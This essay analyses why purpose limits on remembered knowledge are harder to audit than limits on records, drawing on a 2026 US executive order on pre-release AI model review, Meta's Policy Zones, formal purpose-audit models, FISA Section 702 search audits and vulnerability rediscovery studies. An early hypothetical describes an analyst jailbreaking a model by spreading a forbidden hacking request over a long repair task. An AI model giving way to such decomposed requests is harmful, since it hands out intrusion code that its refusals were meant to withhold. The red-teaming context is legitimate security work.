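# Why purpose limits on knowledge are weaker than limits on data

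## The argument and the terms it needs

A purpose limit is a rule that allows people to use information only for stated purposes. For example, a hospital may be allowed to use patient files for treatment but not for marketing. Such rules work on files because an organisation can log, check and delete them. But staff also learn things from the files, and no organisation can log or delete what they remember. Purpose limits on knowledge therefore seem weaker than purpose limits on data.

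Suppose a developer gives a security agency an unreleased AI model so that the agency can find out how attackers might abuse it and the developer can fix the problems. An analyst at the agency works on the model for three weeks. It refuses when she asks outright for code to break into a computer, but it complies when she spreads the request, a piece at a time, over a long repair job. She reports this to the developer. On the last day she returns all her files, including the transcripts, her notes and her copy of the model, but she still remembers how the model fails. If her next job is to attack a foreign system that runs on a similar model, the agency's files will not show whether she followed the rule that her findings were for defence only.

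### Records, knowledge and three kinds of rule

A *record* is information held outside anyone's head, such as a file, log, transcript or database entry. People can count, copy and delete records. *Knowledge* is what a person or an AI system has learned and can act on without going back to the record. The analyst's transcripts are records, and her memory of the trick with the repair job is knowledge. The same fact can exist in both forms, and deleting the transcript doesn't erase the memory. An AI system trained on her transcripts would be hard to classify, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are a file that someone can delete, but what it learned is spread through that file and shows up only in what the system does. She found a *model weakness*, a way to make an AI model fail or misbehave.

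*Access* means obtaining information, and *use* means letting it change what one does. Access happens at a particular time and place, such as when the analyst opened a transcript at ten on Tuesday. Use is harder to identify because it depends on what she would have done otherwise. She obviously uses the information if she repeats a trick from the transcript against another model, but she also uses it if it leads her to try a promising line of attack first or drop a hopeless one early. An organisation that wants to control use will often control access instead, because it can observe access.

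A purpose limit differs from secrecy, which concerns who may know something, and from a retention limit, which concerns how long an organisation may keep a record. Suppose the analyst tells nobody about the weakness, deletes every record on schedule, and a year later exploits the weakness in an operation. She has kept the secret and met the retention limit but broken the purpose limit. Suppose instead that she tips off a friend at a software company, who uses the tip to protect the company's own product. She has broken secrecy but not the purpose limit, because the information was used only for defence. An agency can therefore prove that it kept a secret and wiped its disks on time without proving that it respected the purpose limit.

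### Flaw, method, skill

People learn three kinds of things from restricted material, each more general than the last. For example, a government asks a tax adviser to look for loopholes in a draft law. He finds that one clause lets a company deduct the same loan twice. This is knowledge of a *flaw*, one particular weakness. He then notices that double deductions tend to occur wherever two clauses define "owner" differently, so comparing definitions is a quick way to find and exploit them. This is a *method*, a general way of exploiting a class of weaknesses. When he returns to his private clients after a month of this work, he has also become better at reading tax law and can spot loopholes of kinds he has never seen, which is a *skill*.

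If Parliament rewrites the clause, his knowledge of the flaw becomes useless, but his method of comparing definitions may still work on next year's law or another country's. A rule can specify the flaw exactly ("do not advise clients on this clause"). A rule against the method would forbid him to compare definitions, which any competent adviser does, and a rule against using his skill would effectively stop him from working.

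The analyst's case is similar. The exact wording that got past this model's refusals is a flaw, which the developer can train away. Spreading a forbidden request over a long task is a method, and it may work on other developers' models. Her sharper sense of where models' refusals fail is a skill. The agency has good reason to want her to keep that skill, because its next defensive review depends on it. A purpose limit on her knowledge therefore has to separate permitted from prohibited uses of an ability that the agency is deliberately building.

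### Executive Order 14409

The question became practical in the United States on June 2, 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under section 3, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government systems and breaks into foreign ones, decides which models are "covered". The director consults other officials and applies a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyber operations. A model can be labelled covered even if its developer declines to take part, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to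 NSA*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the same director sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check.

A tester who wants to know what an attacker could get out of a model will probably have to test its refusals, as the analyst did, although a benchmark of the model's capabilities doesn't list the ways it fails. The US Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the 30-day review as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive applications, both of which are part of the NSA's work, and notes that it may reveal vulnerabilities earlier. Companies that take part may also face questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), so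 reviewers could learn much more than they find through their own tests.

In return, the developer gets conditions on the government's access. Section 3(b)(ii) makes that access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, ending in "use, and nondisclosure requirements". If the order contains a purpose limit, it depends on the word "use". The order does not define the word, and it is grammatically unclear whether "use" stands alone or belongs with intellectual property. The requirements also apply to *access to models*, and the text does not mention what reviewers learn while they have that access.

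Enforcement is even weaker. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal authority, which for the NSA includes foreign intelligence work. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, its agencies or their employees, so a developer who suspected the analyst of reusing knowledge of a weakness in its model could not sue under the order. A separate signed agreement might give the developer more protection, depending on its terms.

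The details were left to a framework, which officials finished by the August 1 deadline. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was supposed to set out the use and nondisclosure terms. The White House has not published it, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs. Officials from several agencies would take part. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gave a similar account and added that the government wants models as close to launch-ready as possible. This makes what the analyst remembers more valuable, because the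 model she tested will be nearly the same as the one the public gets.

Secure storage and access logs are controls on records. Neither account mentions a rule about what reviewers may later do with what they learned. There may be no such rule, or the people who talked to reporters may not have thought it worth mentioning.

Attempts to get the framework's text have failed so far. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) recounts that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it on September 1. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. The government's index, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds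 All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), lists the framework as a seven-page document dated July 31. The grounds for withholding it include the exemption for national security secrets, although in August a White House official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified and simply not for general circulation. Seven pages leave little room for a detailed rule on what reviewers remember, though annexes or separate agreements could contain one. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

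In September 2026 six AI companies signed a separate, voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines under that accord, including one at the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). These commitments loosely bind the companies and do not cover what a government reviewer does with a weakness.

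Critics of the framework have mostly raised other concerns. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, asks what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can contest a decision and what the public will be told. These are fair questions about discretion and secrecy, but answering all five would not necessarily settle how the analyst may later use what she has learned.

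### The argument in six premises

The case for thinking that purpose limits on knowledge are the weaker kind has six premises.

1. **Use of records leaves traces.** When the analyst opens, copies or forwards a transcript, a computer can log the event and an auditor can read the log.
2. **Use of knowledge leaves none of its own.** When she recalls the weakness, no system registers it. Her later actions may leave traces, but these can look the same whether she remembered the weakness or found it afresh.
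3. **People cannot set knowledge aside.** Even if she means to obey, she cannot work as she would have worked had she never seen the model.
4. **Pieces combine.** She may carry away only scraps that seem harmless one by one, and later put them together into something the rule was meant to protect.
5. **Staff move.** Agencies shift people between defensive and offensive jobs, and what they know goes with them.
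6. **Barriers fail once someone has learned something.** An agency can keep files and conversations from passing between two teams. It cannot put a wall between the analyst and her own memory.

Therefore, the argument concludes, a purpose limit on what she knows is weaker than the same limit on her files.

These claims are of different kinds. Whether recollection leaves a trace depends partly on what counts as evidence, whether people can set knowledge aside is a question for psychology, and whether staff move is personnel policy, which an agency could change by memo. The claims also depend on one another. If people could reliably ignore what they had learned, moving the analyst to an offensive team would do no harm, and a barrier around her would hardly matter. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that they cannot. That claim is probably too strong as worded, but the argument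 needs only that people often fail to set knowledge aside, and that neither they nor anyone else can tell when they have failed.

The conclusion is a comparison, so it can also fail if limits on data are weaker than they look. If logs miss much of what people do with records, or if auditors seldom read the logs, the gap between the two kinds of limit shrinks.

### Three senses of "weaker"

"Weaker" here describes what happens when someone breaks the rule, not how binding the rule is in law, since the same sentence in a contract can cover both the transcript and the memory. The word has three senses.

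A limit can be weaker in the sense that breaches of it are *harder to detect*. The two premises about traces support the claim in this sense. An auditor can look up whether the analyst opened a transcript, but has to rely on circumstantial evidence to show that she remembered one.

A breach of a limit on knowledge can be *harder to reverse*. If the agency discovers that it has kept a transcript too long, it can delete the transcript and every copy it can find. It can take an analyst off the job for drawing on her memory, but she will still know as much as before. The premise about setting knowledge aside matters most here.

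Restricted information can also be *harder to contain*, meaning that it reaches work the rule was supposed to keep it out of. The premises about combination, staff movement and barriers are all relevant to this.

In some ways, records are harder to control than knowledge. A thief can copy a file exactly and for free, and once it is on the internet nobody can recall it, even if the owner noticed the theft within the hour. The analyst's memory fades, and it stays with her unless she passes it on. A badly guarded record may therefore pose a greater risk of spreading. Reversal also depends on the grade of knowledge. When the developer fixes a flaw the analyst found, her memory of it loses its value against the repaired model without anyone having to erase it. Her method may still work on the next model, however, and the repair does not affect her skill.

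## What an audit of records can show

The argument's first premise is that using records leaves traces. To test it, suppose the agency keeps the analyst's files in a system built to enforce a defence-only rule. One of those files is the transcript of the long repair job in which the model gave way. An auditor could look in five places to find out what had happened to that transcript.

A transcript's *purpose label* is a tag, such as "defensive testing only", that the analyst attaches when she saves the file. The auditor can see the label, who attached it and when, but he can't tell from the label whether it is correct. If the analyst forgot to attach one, the transcript won't appear when he searches for labelled files.

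When a colleague tries to open the transcript, the system runs an *access check*, which compares the transcript's label with the colleague's assigned work and either opens the file or refuses. The auditor sees the colleague's name, the time and the result. Refusals may show that someone was looking for material outside their job.

If the colleague finds the transcript through a search, the system prompts for a reason and stores it with the search terms. The auditor then has a statement of purpose, but it comes from the colleague. "Preparing the report to the developer" could be true, false, or true but incomplete.

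A reviewer later draws a sample of these searches and compares the stated reasons with other evidence, such as whether anyone was writing a report that week. Sampling is good at catching repeated misuse but usually misses a single improper search. If the reviewer checks a random 5 percent of searches, the chance of drawing at least one of k improper searches is roughly 1 − 0.95ᵏ. That is 5 percent for one improper search, 40 percent for ten and over 99 percent for a hundred. The reviewer also has to recognise a sampled search as improper.

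Finally, the agency deletes the transcript. The auditor sees an entry for the deletion and can test it by searching disks and backups for any file with the same digital fingerprint (a short code computed from a file's contents). A match proves that a copy survived, but the search can miss copies, because changing one character changes the fingerprint and a photograph of the screen has a different one. "Proof of deletion" therefore shows only that the agency removed the copies it could find. It does not show what an AI model has already learned from the file.

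### Labels that follow the data

Copying is a weak point in this system. If the colleague pastes half the transcript into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet has no label. Meta built software called Policy Zones to deal with this problem.

Meta (2024) explains Policy Zones with an invented rule: banana data may go into smoothies and fruit baskets but not into banana bread. Engineers attach the label BANANA_DATA to a database. When a program reads from that database, the software checks everywhere the program then sends data and flags any destination that lacks the label. An engineer can respond by labelling the destination, blocking the transfer, or marking the transfer as "reclassified", which means no banana data actually reaches the destination. At first the software only logs violations. Once engineers have dealt with those, they switch it to enforcement, which blocks new ones.

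Derived data must carry restrictions at least as strict as those on its source. Meta (2025) describes how the company's data warehouse applies this rule. Suppose a job reads a table of message records and writes a new table that counts how many messages each user sent per day. One program works out which tables the job reads and writes. A second checks the job's purpose and the new table's label against the rules for the source. If both comply, it issues a signed token, which the program that controls access to the tables checks before releasing any data. Similarly, an AI training job takes on the label of the data it reads, and so does the model it produces. A spam filter trained on messaging data therefore carries the messaging label.

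Meta says the software analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. The company's description is better evidence of how the software works than of how rarely it fails, but it does show that software can apply a purpose limit to records automatically on a very large scale.

People still make the difficult decisions. A job that uses labelled data only incidentally still passes the label to everything it produces, so the label can spread to data that no longer needs it. Engineers call this "label creep" and correct it by reclassifying data. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, lists label creep and reclassification among the main difficulties, along with translating privacy rules into code. A mistaken reclassification removes the protection from everything later produced from that data. Engineers can also override the label that the software infers for a training job, and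 some of Meta's systems still relied on older access checks in 2024. An auditor looking for leaks would probably do well to start with the overrides and reclassifications, if the system logs them.

### What an action was for

Policy Zones checks the purpose that engineers declare for a piece of code, but someone who runs a permitted job may have another purpose in mind. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) raised this problem about earlier systems that matched a user's role to a file's label. It argued that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose as well as possible.

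In one example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice with a special test for reading X-rays. He sends a patient's record to his own practice. The rules allow this only for treatment, but he also profits from the referral. In the model, an X-ray settles the diagnosis 90 percent of the time. Otherwise he needs the special test, which works 80 percent of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12 points, and each step of delay multiplies its value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When the X-ray settles the diagnosis, diagnosing at once is worth 12γ, and sending the record away first is worth 12γ², which is always less. A physician acting only for treatment would therefore not send the record to the practice in that case.

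The auditor compares two sets. One contains every course of action that could have produced the log, and the other contains every course that someone planning only for treatment might have followed, excluding plans with steps that add nothing. If the sets do not overlap, the physician broke the rule. They do not overlap when the log shows that he referred a clear X-ray. If he referred an unclear one, they overlap and the audit is inconclusive, because a physician who wanted only the fee would have referred it too. Tschantz and colleagues therefore considered proving compliance with such a rule "practically impossible". *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), an earlier technical report, gives the reason: an auditor sees only behaviour, and people can do exactly the same thing for different purposes.

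What an audit can prove depends on how the rule is worded. Under a rule that records are *only for* treatment, an auditor can sometimes prove a breach but can hardly ever prove compliance. Under a rule that they are *not for* profit, the auditor can prove that a physician complied if no profit-seeking plan could have produced the log, but can hardly ever prove a breach. The authors suggest investigating cases that the forbidden purpose explains and the permitted one does not. At the agency, that might mean looking first at anyone who opened the transcript long after the developer had fixed the model and the defensive project had closed.

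The definition also seems to match what people ordinarily mean by "purpose". Tschantz and colleagues asked 187 people about a hospital case worker who shared a patient's record under a rule that allowed sharing only for treatment. When the case worker had planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95 percent said she had obeyed the rule. When she had planned only to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71 percent said she had broken it. The scenarios stated her plan, which may have pushed people towards judging by it.

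The method requires someone to build a model of the job, and the model takes far more computation once it includes memory. Another model covered a physician who reads records in case the patients come to him later, so it had to include what he had recently read or studied. With two patients and a memory of two actions, it had 1,088 possible states. With three of each, it had 16,250, and one check took up to 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. By the same formula, ten of each would give more than 100 trillion states.

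### The FBI's searches under Section 702

Reviewers have audited one purpose limit on records for years. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Some of those communications are with Americans, so the databases also hold Americans' messages. According to the Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), the FBI may search its share of this material for information about an American only if the search aims to retrieve foreign intelligence, it is reasonably tailored to do so, and specific facts suggest that it will succeed.

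Section 702 of FISA lapsed on June 12, 2026. Collection continues because a court authorises it a year at a time (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The current authorisation dates from March, and by November 18 Congress had not settled whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). On November 20, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were reported to be pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress sits (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

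In about 2016, Justice Department lawyers who regularly check the FBI's searches noticed that more and more of them were improper, and concluded that many of the staff responsible had misunderstood the rule. "Batch jobs", which run many search terms at once, made the problem worse because one mistake could produce many improper searches. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, found that the FBI's procedures in practice violated both the statute and the Constitution, and that its records of searches for Americans were inadequate.

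In 2019 the FBI began requiring staff to write down a justification for each search about an American. Reviewers still found significant violations in 2020 and 2021. Later changes included prior approval for sensitive searches and, in 2023, escalating penalties for repeated negligence. A 2024 law required approval from a supervisor or lawyer before every search about an American. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence adds that the Justice Department must now audit all of these searches within 180 days, so reviewers no longer depend on samples.

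The reported number of searches fell sharply over this period, though the way of counting them also changed.

| Year | Reported searches about Americans | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | all searches, including repeats |
| 2022 | about 200,000 | all searches, including repeats |
| 2022, recounted | 119,383 | different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | different search terms |
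| 2024 | 5,518 | different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | different search terms |

The first two figures come from Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the recount comes from the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, and the rest come from ODNI, whose FBI years run from December to November. The drop from 2021 to 2022 followed a change in the FBI's software that required staff to opt in to searching Section 702 data, where previously they had to opt out. Under the newer counting method, the number fell by 94 percent between 2022 and 2025. That method counts a term once however often the FBI searches for it, so it leaves out repeat searches, each of which could break the rule. Batch jobs inflate the figure, because if one of 50 terms in a batch concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

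The share of improper searches has fallen too. HSToday carried an FBI announcement that 96 percent of searches complied with the rules after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, up from about 82 percent in the FBI's first internal audit. For searches about Americans after the 2024 law, Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported that the Justice Department found a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported a rate of 98.5 percent from the government's privacy oversight board. Most of the remaining violations were slips such as typing errors.

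DOJ OIG warned against drawing strong conclusions from these results because its review covered only one year under the new law, and the FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and its head had just left. Several officials also worried that FBI staff had stopped running searches they should run. Strict auditing may therefore discourage permitted uses as well as forbidden ones.

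A more serious problem is that the compliance rates cover only what the FBI logged as a search. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned of a filter in the FBI's software. It let an agent viewing a foreign target's communications pick one of the target's contacts from a list and read the messages between the two. Just Security argues that this plainly met the legal definition of a search. The FBI had not treated it as one, so it had not counted these searches, and the Justice Department had not audited them. The FBI disabled the filter in early 2025. The department told the court it had no historical data to check whether the searches had been proper.

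The Volokh Conspiracy reported that the department now counts use of the filter as a search and that the FBI records it. But the Brennan Center, a critic of warrantless searches, cites press reports about a 2026 court opinion that is still classified. According to those reports, the FBI has been using another such filter without following the 2024 rules, and the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency have similar tools. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) described an earlier dispute, in which FBI lawyers and Justice Department reviewers disagreed over basic definitions in the law, and poor communication between them delayed reports of violations to the court.

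The first premise needs qualifying because searching a database leaves a trace only if someone has built the system to record that kind of search.

### Limiting use or limiting collection

This history also supports the objection that limits on data are weaker than they look. Critics such as the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle distrust rules on use that come without rules on collection. One reason is that an organisation that already holds the data has many chances to stretch the permitted purposes, and outsiders checking it depend on logs that it designed itself. With the filter, for example, the FBI's own view of what counted as a search determined what the auditors could see.

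Just Security draws a related conclusion, that the FBI should obtain a court's approval before it searches for an American's messages. The messages would already be in the database, so this would restrict access rather than collection, and a judge would examine the reason for a search before anyone read them. The government used to object that so many applications would overwhelm the courts, but that objection is harder to defend now that it reports only a few thousand searches a year.

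Limits on collection prevent permitted uses of information as well as forbidden ones. ODNI estimates that 786 of the FBI's search terms in 2025 served mainly to protect the person searched for, such as a possible victim of a cyberattack, while 3,934 concerned targets or subjects of FBI investigations.

Limits on data often fail, as the objection says. But outsiders know about most of the FBI's failures because reviewers could read the logs, and the court, Congress and the FBI acted on what the reviewers found. The audits show that people can find violations of a limit on records, but they don't show that violations are rare. The filter is the closest case here to a limit on knowledge, because nobody can now reconstruct the searches that used it. Even then, programmers could fix the problem by making the software log each use of the filter.

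### Where the log stops

Even a complete log can track information only until someone reads it. In 2025 the FBI ran 1,081 searches about Americans solely for evidence of a crime, all to meet its duties to disclose or preserve evidence in legal cases. ODNI can report that staff opened the results of 245 such searches because a computer can record when someone opens a result.

The same report also tries to count one kind of use. It states that in 2023, 2024 and 2025 the FBI opened no criminal investigations of Americans, outside national security cases, that were based even partly on Section 702 material. That count requires knowing where the idea for each investigation came from, and an agent who half remembers a message he read the year before may not know.

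When an NSA intelligence report draws on several sources, the agency cannot readily tell from its records which one supplied a reference to an American. Software that merges sources can pass their labels on to the result, as Policy Zones does, but an analyst who reads five documents and then types a paragraph passes on the information without the labels.

Tschantz and colleagues were not much troubled that an auditor cannot prove compliance, because if the log fits a permitted plan, then at worst the person is doing the right things for the wrong reasons. This is reassuring about the physician, because the rule governs the referral, and the referral appears in the log. It is much less reassuring about the analyst. Every log entry from the day she opened the transcript may fit a plan for defence, and those entries will be the same whether or not she draws on the transcript a year later to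 attack a foreign model. The same authors took up the use of information separately in a 2013 paper.

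## What it means to know something and not use it

The argument's second premise is that using knowledge leaves no trace of its own. Testing it requires a definition of use that still makes sense for an analyst who can't forget what she read. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013) propose that a person who knows a fact does not use it if she plans as she would have planned without it, which they call *simulated ignorance*. The definition specifies what she would have to do, whether or not people can actually do it.

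The paper's example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. The network may still open its visitor database for other information, and the gender comes back as part of the same record. An auditor who checked only what data the network accessed could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

### Planning as if ignorant

The definition starts with an agent, which can be a person, an organisation or a computer program. The agent pursues a purpose but is unsure what situation it is in, so it assigns a probability to each possibility. After each action, it observes something and revises the probabilities. Each action earns a reward that measures how well it served the purpose, and later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the plan with the highest expected total.

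Computer scientists call this a partially observable Markov decision process. It has a set of states Q, a set of actions A and a set of observations O. The function τ gives the probability that action a leads from state q to state q′, and ν gives the probability of then observing o. The function ρ gives the reward for each action in each state, and γ is the discount factor, as in the X-ray example. If the agent's beliefs are β, then after doing a and seeing o its belief that it is in state q′ becomes

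β′(q′) = k × ν(o | a, q′) × Σ β(q) τ(q′ | q, a), summing over every state q,

where k is whatever number makes the new beliefs add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. The agent chooses a strategy, meaning an action for every belief it might hold, that maximises the expected value of u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + …, where each u is the reward from one action.

Now suppose a rule forbids the agent to use some fact. The definition treats two observations as equivalent, written o₁ ≡ o₂, if they differ only in that fact. "Female, no ad shown yet" and "male, no ad shown yet" are equivalent in this sense. It then merges each group of equivalent observations into a single observation E, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

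ν(E | a, q′) = Σ ν(o | a, q′), summing over every o in E.

Nothing else in the model changes. An agent that plans in the merged model knows that it saw a member of the group but not which one, so its plan cannot depend on which one it saw.

Whoever interprets the rule has to decide which observations to merge. Some database entries leave the gender blank. An auditor could merge "female", "male" and "blank", or he could merge only "female" and "male" and let the network treat blanks differently. If women's entries are blank much more often than men's, a blank suggests a woman, and under the looser reading the network could use that information without breaking the rule. The analyst's rule raises the same question. It might require her to ignore only how the model failed, or also the fact that it failed. That fact alone is useful, because she can infer from it that a search for weaknesses in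 similar models will probably succeed.

### The advertising example

The network has three ads. Ad 1 earns 9 from a woman and 3 from a man, ad 3 earns the reverse, and ad 2 earns 7 from either. Visitors are equally likely to be women or men, and only the first ad a visitor sees earns anything. Looking up the visitor's gender earns nothing and delays the ad by one step, which multiplies its reward by 0.9.

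| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Look up gender, then show ad 1 to women and ad 3 to men | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| Show ad 2 at once | 7 |
| Look up gender, then show ad 2 anyway | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |
| Show ad 1 or ad 3 at once | (9 + 3) ÷ 2 = 6 |

A network that may use gender should therefore look it up, while one that ignores gender should show ad 2 at once. The figure of 8.1 assumes that the database has an entry for every visitor. If only a fraction p have one and the rest get ad 2, the lookup is worth 6.3 + 1.8p, which exceeds 7 only when p is above about 39 percent.

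This gives the auditor a test. If the log shows a lookup followed by ad 1, the network departed from the ignorant plan twice. The lookup reduced its reward by a tenth for no permitted benefit, and ad 1 is a worse choice than ad 2 for anyone who doesn't know the visitor's gender. If the network makes lookups all day and shows ad 1 to women and ad 3 to men, forbidden use is by far the most likely explanation.

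### Two definitions of obeying the rule

Tschantz and colleagues distinguish two senses in which an agent can obey such a rule. Under the *cognitive* definition, it obeys only if it chose its strategy by looking for the best plan in the merged model. Under the *behaviourist* definition, it obeys if its actions match a best plan in that model, whatever its reasons. A network that shows everyone ad 2 because an advertiser pays it kickbacks satisfies the behaviourist definition but not the cognitive one.

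An audit procedure based on the behaviourist definition goes through the log one action at a time. It works out what the agent would have believed at that point if it had ignored the forbidden fact, and compares the logged action with the best one available. No algorithm can solve every such model exactly, so the procedure uses upper and lower bounds on each action's value. It flags an action only if the action's upper bound is below the lower bound of the best alternative.

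They proved three theorems:

- If the procedure flags a log, the agent broke the rule under both definitions.
- If the procedure could compute exact values and still did not flag a log, the agent obeyed the rule under the behaviourist definition.
- If an agent follows any strategy for the merged model, changing only the forbidden fact in what it observes never changes what it does. Computer scientists call this property *noninterference*.

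As with the physician's referrals, no log can prove that an agent obeyed the cognitive definition. A flag proves only that the agent was not both ignoring the fact and following a best plan for the stated purpose. The agent may have used the fact, or it may have pursued another purpose, misjudged its situation or planned badly.

The behaviourist definition also misses some uses. Suppose ad 2 comes in two equally good versions, and the network has to open the database before it shows any ad. It could show one version to women and the other to men. Each log would match a best plan, so the network would pass the audit, yet an outsider who saw the ads could work out each visitor's gender. The auditor could prevent this by ensuring that only one plan is best, by making the lookup optional and penalising it, or by having the network commit to a plan before it looks. He could also compare how the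 network treats women and men.

### Why the test fails for knowledge of weaknesses

The network's auditor knows what each ad earns, how many visitors are women, and what a network that didn't know their gender would do. The analyst's auditor would have much less information. Suppose she moves to an offensive team and breaks a foreign model in four days. Her auditor would need to know what an expert of her ability would have believed about that model without the defensive review, which attacks she would have tried, and in what order. Her colleagues could guess, but nobody can know, because she has only ever attacked this model after doing the review.

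Noninterference doesn't help much either. An auditor can test it on software by running the same program with and without the forbidden fact, but nobody can do this with the analyst. An agency could do something similar with an AI system if it kept a copy from before the system saw the transcripts.

Knowledge of what doesn't work is harder still to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten plausible ways to attack a model and only one works. An expert with no inside knowledge, trying them in random order, needs 5.5 attempts on average. If the analyst remembers from her review that six of the ten are hopeless, she needs 2.5. Her log will contain at most four attempts, ending with a successful attack that she may never have tried before. An expert without her knowledge would also succeed within four attempts 40 percent of the time.

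The premise is slightly too strong, because a pattern can emerge over many jobs. An ignorant expert would finish five jobs in a row within four attempts each only about 1 percent of the time (0.4⁵). But a very good expert would do so more often, and the analyst is presumably good at her job.

In the easiest remaining case for the auditor, she repeats the trick from the transcript. Even then, she or her team can say they found it independently. Whether anyone should believe them depends on how often people find a weakness without having been told of it, which is called *rediscovery*.

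### How often people find the same flaw

Researchers first measured rediscovery in ordinary software because governments were debating whether to keep flaws secret for hacking or report them for repair. Keeping a flaw secret is riskier if an adversary is likely to find it too.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined a private group's stock of zero-day exploits. A zero-day is a flaw with no publicly released fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The group, code-named BUSBY in the study, developed 207 exploits between 2002 and 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, and its members were active in the markets for such code. Some members had worked for nation-states, as Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported, so the collection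 may have resembled an intelligence agency's.

Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the stock. The rate was 0.87 percent for a 90-day window and 40 percent for the full 14 years. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the group discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. No characteristic of a flaw clearly predicted how long it would last, though the sample may have been too small to reveal one.

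These rates leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept it secret. If a foreign agency discovered one of BUSBY's flaws and started using it, the study could not have detected this, so the true rates were probably higher.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from the records of software makers and an open-source project, and found that at least two different parties had reported 12.7 percent of them. The rate was 10.8 percent for Google's Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. These rates are higher than RAND's but don't necessarily contradict them. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit developers look for different flaws, and use different techniques, from people who publish what they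 find.

Herr and colleagues also mentioned a small piece of evidence from the NSA hacking tools leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Someone else had already discovered and used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak. That would be a rate of 20 percent, but Herr and colleagues advised treating it sceptically because nobody outside the agency knows how much of its stock leaked.

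AI has made these figures look dated. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models have changed vulnerability research, found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. The people who maintain widely used software have also noticed more duplicates:

- Lang (2026), a developer at the software company Red Hat, described several independent groups finding the same issue with language models during the embargo, the period in which a project keeps a flaw secret while it prepares a fix.
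- Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that people report "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once.
- The Linux kernel's guidance on *security bugs* tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day.
- Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, said duplicates from people running the same AI tools on the same code had made its private security list almost unmanageable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

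One controlled test seems to contradict them. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reported that the security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. The models found 121 distinct potential flaws, of which 100 appeared in only one model's results, 20 in two models' results, and one in all three.

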